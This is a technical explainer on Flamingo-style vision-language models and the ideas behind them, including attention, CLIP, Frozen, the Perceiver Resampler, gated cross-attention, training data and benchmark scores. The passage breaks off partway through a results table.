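# Flamingo-style vision-language models and their open replications

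## Before 2022: joining image models to language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph and ask for a caption, or ask how many sheep are in the field. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of feature vectors; a language model, which generates the text; and a mechanism that lets the text depend on the image.

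Flamingo, which DeepMind published in April 2022, combines older ideas into an influential proposal for that connecting mechanism. DeepMind kept an existing vision encoder and language model unchanged and trained new layers to link them. It released neither the trained weights nor the data, so university researchers and the non-profit LAION built an open version, OpenFlamingo, and the company Hugging Face built another, IDEFICS.

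### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often some tens of thousands of entries. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. From the vectors of the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y) = \prod_{\ell} p(y_\ell \mid y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

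Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until it assigns a high probability to real text. To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, appends it and repeats.

Almost all modern language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure. In a language model, each layer has two blocks. The self-attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them.

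Attention needs three vectors per token, a query, a key and a value, which the layer gets by multiplying the token's vector by three trained matrices. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token, which gives a score for each. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output for that token is the average of all the values under those weights. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

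$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division is needed because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to train on. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

A language model must not use later words, so the attention layer sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Because of this masking, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model can store them in a KV cache and reuse them at every step.

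Each block also has a residual connection, which adds the block's output to its input. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the result is $x + \text{Block}(x)$. A block that outputs zero therefore changes nothing, and Flamingo uses this to add new layers to a trained model without changing the model's output at the start of training.

Self-attention takes queries, keys and values from the same sequence. In cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it to connect the two halves of their translation system, so that each position in the German sentence under construction could draw on every position in the English original. With text vectors $X$ and image features $Z$ in place of the two sentences, the same operation reads:

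$$\text{CrossAttention}(X,Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW^{Q})(ZW^{K})^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)ZW^{V}$$

Here $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are trained matrices. The output has one vector per text token regardless of the number of image features, so the text sequence does not grow. The alternative design, token insertion, puts the image features into the text sequence, where ordinary self-attention processes them.

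### Vision encoders that learn from captions

For years, researchers usually trained vision encoders to sort images into a fixed list of hand-labelled categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned from captions instead, using 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives $N \times N$ similarity scores. Only the $N$ scores on the diagonal belong to true pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, times a learned scaling factor, the loss is

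$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right text for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each text. Researchers call this contrastive training. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared the true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

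CLIP can classify images with no further training. The user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP chooses the category whose sentence scores highest against the image. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

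But CLIP cannot generate text. It outputs one number for each pair of image and text, so somebody has to supply the candidate texts for it to rank. That works for "cat or dog?" but not for "what is odd about this picture?", where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Radford and colleagues acknowledged this limitation compared with captioning, which can produce new sentences. They had tried captioning first but abandoned it because it took too much compute. Their captioning model learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted a caption's words without their order, and the contrastive objective was a further four times more efficient than that baseline.

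*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) began from the same gap. A contrastive model produces good image features, but its text half can't generate text about them. Its vision encoder can still supply image features to another system that does generate text. For that purpose, the single summary vector is less useful than the layer below it, where many vision encoders have a separate feature vector for each small square patch of the image. A later network can use these vectors to draw on separate parts of the picture.

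### In-context learning

The case for attaching those features to a large language model was that such models had begun to perform new text tasks from only a few examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, getting a language model to do a particular task well usually meant fine-tuning it, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few worked examples, called shots, into the prompt. For instance, a prompt might list some English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated English word, so that the likeliest continuation is its translation. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

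On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that GPT-3 had to answer without any reference text, accuracy was 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. The 71.2% result matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also answered without reference text. Results on other tasks were more mixed, and GPT-3 did poorly even with examples on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models tended to benefit more from examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training, and the same question applies to prompts that contain pictures.

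### How to read the scores

Three scores come up throughout the literature on these models, and all three are easy to misread.

CIDEr grades captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, compare a machine's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. They count the word sequences of length one to four in each sentence and give a low weight to sequences that turn up across many images ("a picture of"). For each length $n$, this turns a sentence $s$ into a vector $g^n(s)$. The score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate $c$ and the $m$ human captions $s_j$:

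$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}, \qquad \text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n(c)$$

The version in common use is CIDEr-D, a modification by the same three researchers that penalizes captions of the wrong length, limits the credit for repeated words and multiplies the score by ten. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) adopted it for its public scoring server. When Chen and colleagues scored a new human caption against five others for the same image, it got 0.854. Papers usually multiply by a further 100, which gives 85.4. Scores can exceed 100, and by 2022 the best captioning systems scored above 140 on COCO, the standard set of everyday photographs. CIDEr measures closeness to the typical human caption, so these systems outscored people without describing images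 better. Vedantam and colleagues warned that the most typical caption is often not the one people like best. A higher CIDEr therefore means more conventional wording about the right things, and the score is most useful for comparing systems on the same images.

VQA accuracy grades short answers to questions about images. For their dataset, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected ten human answers to each question and gave a machine's answer the score

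$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

To score machines and people the same way, they average this over every group of nine of the ten answers. An answer that four people gave earns full marks, and one that three people gave earns 0.9. People score 83.3% on the original dataset, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling.

The bigger problem is that a system can answer many questions correctly without seeing the image. On the first VQA dataset, a program that answered "yes" to everything got 29.7%, and a model given only the question got 48.8%. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) puts the score for always answering "yes" to yes/no questions at 71%, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) describes a second version, VQAv2, which reduces the problem by pairing each question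 with two similar images that have different answers. Models that had done well on the first version did markedly worse on the second. Even so, a VQA score means little without the same system's score on the questions alone.

ROC AUC grades yes/no classification, and it matters here because of one test, the Hateful Memes dataset of Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. The task is to tell hateful memes from harmless ones, and the dataset includes harmless near-copies with only the image or only the text changed. A line such as "love the way you smell today" is kind over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. A model gives each meme a score for how likely it is to be hateful. Any cut-off on that score flags some share of the hateful memes (the true positive rate, TPR) and some share of the harmless ones (the false positive rate, FPR). *Vilio*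 (2020), an entry in the competition on this dataset, writes the area under the resulting curve as

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_{0}^{1} \text{TPR}\big(\text{FPR}^{-1}(x)\big)\,dx$$

The Hateful Memes benchmark reports AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful meme higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 out of 100, and a text-only model that Kiela and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset reached 69.0, so a score in the high sixties is no evidence that a system used the images. Their best model that used both image and text reached 75.4. Trained annotators were right 84.7% of the time, but that figure is accuracy and cannot be compared directly with AUROC.

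### *Frozen*, and the risk of forgetting

Researchers had already used pretrained language models to write captions before 2021. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) cites two such systems as related work in which the image side stayed fixed while training on captions continued to change the language model. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data can wreck abilities that a network gained from old data. A captioning loss doesn't measure whether the model can still answer trivia questions, for example, so training will change a weight to improve captions even if the change damages that ability.

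Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, did the reverse. They froze a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on web text, keeping its weights fixed, and trained a vision encoder from scratch to feed it. They called the system *Frozen*.

The encoder reduces an image to one vector, and a matrix maps that vector to two vectors the size of token embeddings. These two go before the caption as though they were its first two words, which makes *Frozen* an early case of token insertion. The language model computes the probability of the real caption given those two vectors. The training signal then passes back through all the language model's layers without changing them and updates the encoder to make the caption more probable. The researchers stopped training after roughly one pass through about three million image-text pairs, which took 12 hours.

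At test time, *Frozen* could take several images in one prompt, each followed by its text, which made it possible to test in-context learning with images. *Frozen* had trained only on captions, so question answering was a new task for it. The table gives its accuracy on VQAv2 alongside that of the variants trained for comparison.

| System | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen* | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
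| Same, but language model fine-tuned on the captions | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Same as *Frozen*, but all images blacked out | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Whole system trained from scratch on the captions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second row is the evidence for freezing the language model. Fine-tuning it on captions made it worse at the new task, and it gained only 5.2 points from four shots, against 8.7 for *Frozen*. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, four shots raised *Frozen* from 5.9 to 12.6 but the fine-tuned version only from 4.2 to 4.6. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attributed the damage to the small amount of caption data compared with the much larger amount of text that the language model had trained on. The experiment is indirect, since it tests questions about images and not the model's skills on plain text, but it fits the forgetting account well. The bottom row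 is also consistent with it. Training on three million captions alone taught the system nothing about answering questions, so whatever ability *Frozen* had came from the text.

In the third row, a version that never received a usable image scored 33.3 with four shots, only 4.9 points below *Frozen*. Most of *Frozen*'s score therefore came from the language model guessing plausible answers. *Frozen* reached 48.4 when trained on VQAv2 questions, and a specialised system of the period reached 73.8.

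Other tests also showed a real but small effect. After examples that paired made-up words such as "dax" and "blicket" with pictures of two kinds of object, *Frozen* named a new picture correctly 58.9% of the time at best, where chance is 50%. With five kinds of object it did no better than chance. In some cases *Frozen* could apply knowledge learned from text to images. When shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it could name the Wright brothers. The captions it was trained on had general words in place of proper names, so that fact can only have come from the language model's training on text. The paper's examples of this kind are hand-picked, though, and each took about five attempts.

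Freezing the language model's weights prevented it from forgetting, but the model received everything about an image in just two vectors and had no layers dedicated to using them. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues suggested that a more elaborate way of mixing vision and language might do better, and left it for later work. Three of the six also worked on Flamingo, which came out ten months later.

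## 2022: how the Flamingo architecture works

Like *Frozen*, Flamingo never changes its language model's weights, but it turns each picture into 64 vectors instead of two. It keeps these vectors outside the text and adds layers inside the language model that pass information from the vectors to the words. The vision encoder is also frozen, so training changes only the parts that connect it to the language model.

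Flamingo, which contains DeepMind's Chinchilla language models, generates text from prompts that mix images and text. One example prompt from Alayrac and colleagues contains three photographs. The first shows a chinchilla, with the caption "This is a chinchilla. They are mainly found in Chile." The second shows a shiba dog, with the caption "This is a shiba. They are very popular in Japan." The third shows a flamingo, and its caption breaks off after "This is". The largest Flamingo model continued with "a flamingo. They are found in the Caribbean and South America."

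The prompt contains no instructions, and only the two finished captions show that a caption should name the animal and then a place. The example is hand-picked, so it illustrates the mechanism but not how often the model gets such prompts right.

Software first converts the prompt into one text sequence. A short tag marks the place of each photograph, and a special "end of chunk" token closes each caption before the next photograph. The language model had no such token, so Alayrac and colleagues added it to the vocabulary and trained it. When Flamingo writes a caption, it stops when it predicts this token. The photographs are processed separately, starting with the vision encoder.

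### From pixels to features

Flamingo resizes each photograph to fit 320 × 320 pixels without distorting it and pads any leftover border with an average value. The frozen vision encoder then processes the photographs one at a time. The encoder is an NFNet-F6, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters over the image to produce increasingly coarse grids of feature vectors. Each vector in the last grid describes one region of the photograph.

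Alayrac and colleagues trained this encoder themselves, using the same two-part contrastive loss as CLIP and batches of 16,384 image-text pairs, then discarded the text encoder. They judged encoders more by how well they matched images with full captions than by how well they named categories, because Flamingo needs features of the whole scene, not just the main object. During contrastive training, the encoder averaged its grid of features into one vector per image. Flamingo instead uses the whole grid, flattened into a list.

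Freezing the encoder also saves computation, because training doesn't backpropagate through it. The researchers could therefore use images of 320 pixels per side, although they had trained the encoder at 288.

Flamingo processes video the same way as images. In training, it takes eight frames from each clip, one per second, and the encoder handles each frame separately. Flamingo then adds a learned vector, the time embedding, to every feature of a frame, with a different vector for each position in the clip. Attention computes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so without the time embeddings a clip of a man sitting down would produce the same result as the clip played backwards. Flamingo treats an image as a video with a single frame.

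Training produced only eight time embeddings, but at test time Alayrac and colleagues used 30 frames at three per second. They interpolated linearly to get the missing embeddings, so a frame halfway between two trained positions gets the average of their embeddings. The features have no embedding for their position within the frame. The researchers tried adding one and found no improvement, probably because a convolutional network already encodes position in the values of its features.

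### The Perceiver Resampler

The list of features grows with the image's resolution and the number of frames, and every word of text would have to attend to all of it in every new layer. The Perceiver Resampler therefore compresses the list to 64 visual tokens, whatever its length.

The idea comes from *Perceiver*, a 2021 paper by Jaegle and colleagues. They proposed a single transformer for all kinds of input, so that researchers would not have to redesign their networks when the input changed, for example from one camera image to a stereo pair or to sound. The model relies on a small, fixed set of learned vectors that collect information from an input of any size by cross-attention.

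Flamingo's version starts with 64 learned vectors of 1,536 numbers each, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. Let $X_f$ be the flattened features of one image or video, with the time embeddings already added, and let $[X_f; X]$ be the two lists joined end to end. The Resampler has six layers, and layer $i$ makes two updates:

$$X \leftarrow X + \text{Attention}_i\big(Q{=}X,\; K{=}V{=}[X_f; X]\big)$$

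$$X \leftarrow X + \text{FFW}_i(X)$$

FFW is a feed-forward block, and the first formula leaves out the trained query, key and value matrices.

The 64 vectors start with the same values for every image. In the first layer, each vector produces a query, scores all the features of the chinchilla photograph against it, and adds the weighted average of those features to itself, so the vectors now carry information about this photograph. The second layer builds its queries from the updated vectors, so what the first layer collected can affect which features the second one weights highly. After six layers, the 64 vectors are the visual tokens for the chinchilla. The shiba and flamingo images go through the same six layers separately.

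The keys and values include $X$ itself, so the 64 vectors can exchange information with each other in the same step that they draw on the image. *Perceiver* leaves $X$ out of the keys and values, but Alayrac and colleagues found that including it worked slightly better. The Resampler also beat a plain transformer and a simple feed-forward network in their comparisons.

If each frame gave 100 features, a 30-frame video would give 3,000. Letting every feature attend to every other would take 9 million scores per attention head in each layer, while the Resampler would need 64 × 3,064, or about 196,000. Each word of the text would then attend to 64 visual tokens instead of 3,000 features. Vo notes that this also lets the language model handle single images, series of images and video frames through one interface.

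The drawback is that the token budget does not depend on the image's content. A blank wall and a page of small print both get 64 tokens, so the Resampler has to drop much more from the page. Alayrac and colleagues observed Flamingo reading text in images, sometimes rather small text, but in selected samples.

### The gated blocks

The 64 tokens still have to reach the language model. Flamingo leaves the language model's own layers as they are and inserts a new block before some of them. Alayrac and colleagues call it GATED XATTN-DENSE, where "xattn" stands for cross-attention and "dense" for a feed-forward block. With the text vectors $Y$, one row per token, and the visual tokens $X$, the new block computes

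$$Y' = Y + \tanh(\alpha_{\text{xattn}})\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(Y, X)$$

$$Y'' = Y' + \tanh(\alpha_{\text{dense}})\cdot \text{FFW}(Y')$$

The frozen layer then does what it always did, with $Y''$ as its input:

$$Y''' = Y'' + \text{SelfAttention}(Y''), \qquad Y_{\text{out}} = Y''' + \text{FFW}_{\text{frozen}}(Y''')$$

When cross-attention processes the word "is" in the unfinished caption, the query comes from the vector for "is", and the output is a mixture of values from the 64 tokens of the flamingo photograph. The new feed-forward block then processes the combined vector and passes the result to the frozen layer.

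The two gates, $\alpha_{\text{xattn}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{dense}}$, are single trainable numbers, and each new block has its own pair. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and zero to zero. Both gates start at zero.

Suppose that the vector for "is" had only two entries, (2.00, −1.00), and that the cross-attention produced (0.60, 1.00). The first update then gives:

| $\alpha_{\text{xattn}}$ | $\tanh(\alpha_{\text{xattn}})$ | Added to the text vector | Text vector afterwards |
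|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2.00, −1.00) |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | (0.277, 0.462) | (2.277, −0.538) |
| 2 | 0.964 | (0.578, 0.964) | (2.578, −0.036) |

When the gate is zero, cross-attention leaves the vector unchanged, and the feed-forward step works the same way with its own gate. Both gates start at zero, so Flamingo begins training with exactly the outputs of the original language model, whatever random values the new layers contain. When the gate is 0.5, a little under half of the cross-attention's output is added to the vector. The gate cannot amplify that output because tanh never exceeds one.

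Without the gates, the new blocks would add random numbers to the text vectors at many depths of the pretrained model, and the frozen layers could not adjust to them. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gates, training became unstable and the model's scores fell.

It may seem that a block with a closed gate could never learn. In fact the gate itself can move. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, its gradient with respect to the gate is

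$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{\text{xattn}}} = \big(1-\tanh^2(\alpha_{\text{xattn}})\big)\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y'},\ \text{CrossAttention}(Y,X)\right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. At zero the factor in front equals one, so the gate gets a full training signal. The weights inside the cross-attention get theirs multiplied by $\tanh(0) = 0$, and so does the Resampler, whose output only matters through these blocks. In the very first step, then, the gates move while the weights behind them get no signal. Once the gates have left zero, the rest of the new parts begins to learn too.

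Alayrac and colleagues tracked the gates of their smallest model through training. The gates' absolute values rose quickly from zero in all 24 layers, which the team took as a sign that the whole stack uses visual information. The values tended to be larger in deeper layers, but the team was more cautious about interpreting this, because the size of the numbers that a gate multiplies may also vary with depth. A larger gate therefore does not necessarily add more to the model's computation.

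The term "gated attention" has since taken on a second meaning in work on text-only models. Raschka's *Gated Attention* describes a sigmoid gate, with values between 0 and 1, that controls how strongly the attention result flows onward at each token. The language models Qwen and Trinity Large use it. Flamingo's gate is a single number per layer, the same for every token and image. Its main purpose is to start training safely, whereas the newer gates let a layer suppress an unhelpful attention result at one token but not at another.

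### One image at a time

Three photographs, with 192 visual tokens in total, precede the third caption of the example prompt. Each text token can attend only to the 64 tokens of the latest image before it, so the words of that caption can attend only to the third photograph. Alayrac and colleagues write this rule as a function $\phi$, which gives for each position in the text the number of the last image before it, or 0 if there is none.

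| Text | $\phi$ | Chinchilla photo (64 tokens) | Shiba photo (64 tokens) | Flamingo photo (64 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any text before the first image | 0 | masked | masked | masked |
| "This is a chinchilla. They are mainly found in Chile." | 1 | open | masked | masked |
| "This is a shiba. They are very popular in Japan." | 2 | masked | open | masked |
| "This is" | 3 | masked | masked | open |

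The layer blocks these tokens the way a language model blocks later words. If a prompt has no images, Flamingo behaves like the plain language model.

The probability of the text $y$ given the images $x$ extends the language-model formula by one term:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p\big(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\le \ell}\big), \qquad x_{\le \ell} = \{x_i \mid i \le \phi(\ell)\}$$

Here $y_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens before position $\ell$ and $x_{\le \ell}$ for all the images before it. For the word after "This is", the formula therefore includes the images of the chinchilla and the shiba, although the mask blocks both.

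The frozen self-attention layers resolve the conflict by letting every word attend to all earlier words. In the first gated block, the words of the chinchilla caption attend to the chinchilla's visual tokens, which changes the words' vectors. In the next frozen layer, the words "This is" at the end of the prompt can attend to those changed vectors, and so receive information about the first photograph through its caption. The same thing happens at every later gated block.

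This detour limits what the model can use from earlier images. The vectors of the chinchilla caption depend only on what comes before them, so a question at the end of the prompt cannot affect them. If that question asked which of the animals was standing on grass, the model could not attend to the chinchilla's visual tokens to answer it. The grass in the first photograph would help only if the vectors of the first caption already carried that information. The model can still compare images to some extent. In one of the paper's selected dialogues, Flamingo identified three pictures as a cartoon flamingo, a real one and a 3D model of one.

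Alayrac and colleagues also tried a less restrictive design in which every word attends to all earlier images, but it did clearly worse in their smallest model. They suspect this is because nothing in the cross-attention then explicitly marks which visual tokens belong to which image. To fix this, they numbered the image tags and added a learned vector for each image's position in the sequence, but both methods were less robust when the number of images differed between training and testing.

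The rule also needs an exception for web pages, which supply part of Flamingo's training data. The text about a picture comes after it on some pages ("That was my dog!") and before it on others ("This is my dog!"), and the researchers had no general way to tell which. So for each page they chose at random, with equal probability, whether its words should attend to the previous image or the next one. This pairs text with the wrong image about half of the time, but it gave slightly better results than always using the previous image or always using the next. At test time, the image always comes before its text.

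### From 5 images in training to 32 in a prompt

When Flamingo trained on web pages, each sequence had 256 text tokens and at most five images. Yet Alayrac and colleagues tested the models with up to 32 worked examples, each with an image or video, and most scores were higher with 32 examples than with four.

A model trained on sequences of five images can handle thirty because of the mask, which has a word in the thirtieth example attend to 64 visual tokens, just like a word in the first. None of the weights in the Resampler or the gated blocks is tied to an image's position in the sequence, so the model can process the thirtieth image with the weights it already has. If the model used learned position vectors for images, training on five would leave it without a trained vector for the sixth.

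With more examples in the prompt, the text gets longer, and the frozen self-attention layers process it. DeepMind had trained the Chinchilla models on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, and Flamingo keeps their weights unchanged. The ability to pick up a pattern from many examples in a long prompt comes from that earlier training on text. Keeping the visual tokens out of the text sequence also matters, because 32 images with 64 tokens each would fill all 2,048 positions.

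Text length also limits how many examples a prompt can include. In VisDial, a test of dialogue about images, a single example has 21 sentences. A prompt with 32 examples would contain between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and language models tend to do poorly on sequences much longer than those in their training, so Alayrac and colleagues stopped at 16. On other tasks, results level off soon after 32 examples.

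A long prompt also requires more computation. If many questions share the same worked examples, the model can process the examples once and reuse them from the KV cache, and computation then grows linearly with the number of examples. Without this reuse, it grows quadratically.

### Three sizes

Alayrac and colleagues built Flamingo in three sizes, each on a different frozen Chinchilla language model. The number of gated blocks added to the language model also varies. All three Flamingo models use the same vision encoder, and they keep the Resampler the same size because training became unstable when it was enlarged along with the language model.

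| | Flamingo-3B | Flamingo-9B | Flamingo-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: Chinchilla language model | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 70 billion |
| Frozen: vision encoder | 435 million | 435 million | 435 million |
| Trained: gated blocks | 1.2 billion | 1.6 billion | 10 billion |
| Trained: Perceiver Resampler | 194 million | 194 million | 194 million |
| Total parameters | 3.2 billion | 9.3 billion | 80 billion |
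| Trained share of the total | 43% | 19% | 13% |
| Layers in the language model | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| Gated blocks | 24, one before every layer | 10, one before every 4th layer | 12, one before every 7th layer |
| Length of a text vector | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

The gated blocks always start at the first layer, so an 80-layer model with a block at every seventh layer has 12 blocks, not 11. The paper's text gives 1.4 billion and 1.8 billion new parameters for the two smaller models, which matches the combined total for the gated blocks and the Resampler.

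A gated block is about as large as the frozen layer that follows it. In the 80B model, the 12 blocks average roughly 0.83 billion parameters and the 80 frozen layers about 0.88 billion. Most of a block's weights are in the two matrices of its feed-forward half, which have $8D^2$ entries for text vectors of length $D$. In the 80B model, that comes to 537 million per block and 6.4 billion over all 12. The small model has a block at every layer, which roughly doubles the size of its language model. The same pattern in the 80B model would have added nearly 67 billion trainable parameters.

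Trained parameters also take up much more memory than frozen ones. Alayrac and colleagues stored each frozen weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. They stored each trained weight in 32 bits, along with two 32-bit running averages used by the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. That makes 12 bytes per trained parameter. In the 80B model, the frozen parts take up about 141 gigabytes and the trained parts about 122, even though the trained parts are only an eighth of the model. A gated block at every layer would have raised the memory for the trained parts to about 800 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results that training has to store. Even with fewer blocks, the researchers had to split the model across 16 chips.

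DeepMind tested the trade-off between training speed and quality on small models and applied the result to the large ones, adding as many cross-attention blocks as the hardware allowed. In the 3B model, adding a block at every fourth layer instead of every layer made training much faster and lowered the scores only a little. Nobody ran that comparison at 80 billion parameters, so the choice to add a block at every seventh layer in the largest model is based on the hardware limit and the assumption that the trade-off still holds at that size.

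## 2022: Flamingo's training data, results and ablations

The gated blocks and the Resampler start with random weights, so they learn to process images entirely from DeepMind's training data. Alayrac and colleagues used four datasets from the web and no data labelled for machine learning. DeepMind has not published any of the four datasets.

### Four closed datasets

The interleaved dataset, M3W (MultiModal MassiveWeb), contains 43.3 million web pages, almost all in English. They hold 185 million images and 182 gigabytes of text, or about four images and four kilobytes of text per page. DeepMind collected the pages over several months in 2021, extracted the text and images from their HTML, and kept them in their original order. The team filtered out sexually explicit material but deliberately left in other offensive content. The dataset also contains many repeated passages.

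The largest dataset, ALIGN, pairs images with their alt-text, the description that a web page stores for people who can't see the image. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) introduced the dataset, which it described as more than a billion noisy pairs, to train a contrastive model similar to CLIP. Flamingo trained on 1.8 billion pairs.

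Because alt-text is often short and careless, DeepMind built a second set of image-text pairs, LTIP (Long Text & Image Pairs), with 312 million longer and better descriptions. The team chose the source websites carefully and used software to remove irrelevant dates and places from the captions. VTP (Video & Text Pairs) has 27 million clips, about 22 seconds long on average, each with a sentence describing it.

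In a side experiment, the average LTIP pair was more useful for training than the average ALIGN pair, which suggests that the better captions were worth the effort. The team trained a small contrastive model on each set of image-text pairs and tested it on ImageNet classification without further training. The model trained on LTIP classified 40.8% of the photographs correctly and the one trained on ALIGN 35.2%, although ALIGN is almost six times larger. Both runs processed about two billion pairs, which is roughly one pass through ALIGN and more than six through LTIP.

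| Dataset | Contents | Size | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | web pages with images in place | 43.3 million pages | 1.0 |
| ALIGN | images with alt-text | 1.8 billion pairs | 0.2 |
| LTIP | images with longer descriptions | 312 million pairs | 0.2 |
| VTP | short videos with a sentence each | 27 million pairs | 0.03 |

### One loss for all four

Flamingo learns by predicting text. For each dataset $\mathcal{D}_m$, the loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the average negative log-probability of the real text $y$ given the images or videos $x$, and the total is a weighted sum over the four:

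$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=1}^{4}\lambda_m\,\mathcal{L}_m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_m = -\underset{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_m}{\text{mean}}\ \log p(y \mid x)$$

The table's last column lists the weights $\lambda_m$. Alayrac and colleagues found that tuning them was key to good results. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 256-token page excerpt counts for more than a short caption even before the weights are applied.

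For each update, the team computed one gradient on a batch from each dataset, multiplied each gradient by its weight and added them up:

$$g = 1.0\,g_{\text{M3W}} + 0.2\,g_{\text{ALIGN}} + 0.2\,g_{\text{LTIP}} + 0.03\,g_{\text{VTP}}$$

Flamingo was trained with gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients from all the datasets before updating the model's weights. The alternative, round robin, updates the weights after every batch, so a step that suits web pages is followed by one that suits alt-text. Round robin did clearly worse in the 3B model, and Alayrac and colleagues think this is because its gradients vary more from one update to the next.

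The tokenizer gives many words a different token depending on whether a space comes before them, so the team put a space in front of half of the captions, chosen at random. This raised scores substantially across tasks.

Training the 80B model took 1,536 of Google's TPUv4 chips for 15 days, or about 550,000 chip-hours.

### Sixteen benchmarks, five of them for development

Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 tasks, eight with images and eight with video. They used five of these to choose between designs (COCO, VQAv2 and OK-VQA for images, MSVDQA and VATEX for video). Because this favours designs that happen to score well on those five, they made no design decisions using the other 11. They also used two classification benchmarks, ImageNet and Kinetics700, during development, and they report those results separately.

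For each test question, the prompt contained 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 worked examples. On open-ended tasks the model wrote its answer, and on closed tasks it chose the most probable of the permitted answers. Almost all tasks used one of two prompt templates, one for questions and one for everything else. Trying several prompts on each task and keeping the best would have used extra labelled examples without counting them.

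Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts still contained two examples from the task, with their text but without their images. The model could learn from them what an answer looks like, for instance that it should be one or two words long.

### The scores in 2022

The table covers 11 of the 16 tasks. The last two columns give the best fine-tuned system that Alayrac and colleagues listed in 2022 and the number of labelled examples it trained on. COCO and Flickr30K are captioning tasks scored with CIDEr, and Hateful Memes uses ROC AUC.

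| Task | 3B, 32 shots | 9B, 32 shots | 80B, 0 shots | 80B, 4 shots | 80B, 32 shots | Best fine-tuned | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 45.9 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| MSVDQA (video questions) | 42.6 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 41.7 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 27,000 |
| Flickr30K | 71.2 | 72.8 | 67.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
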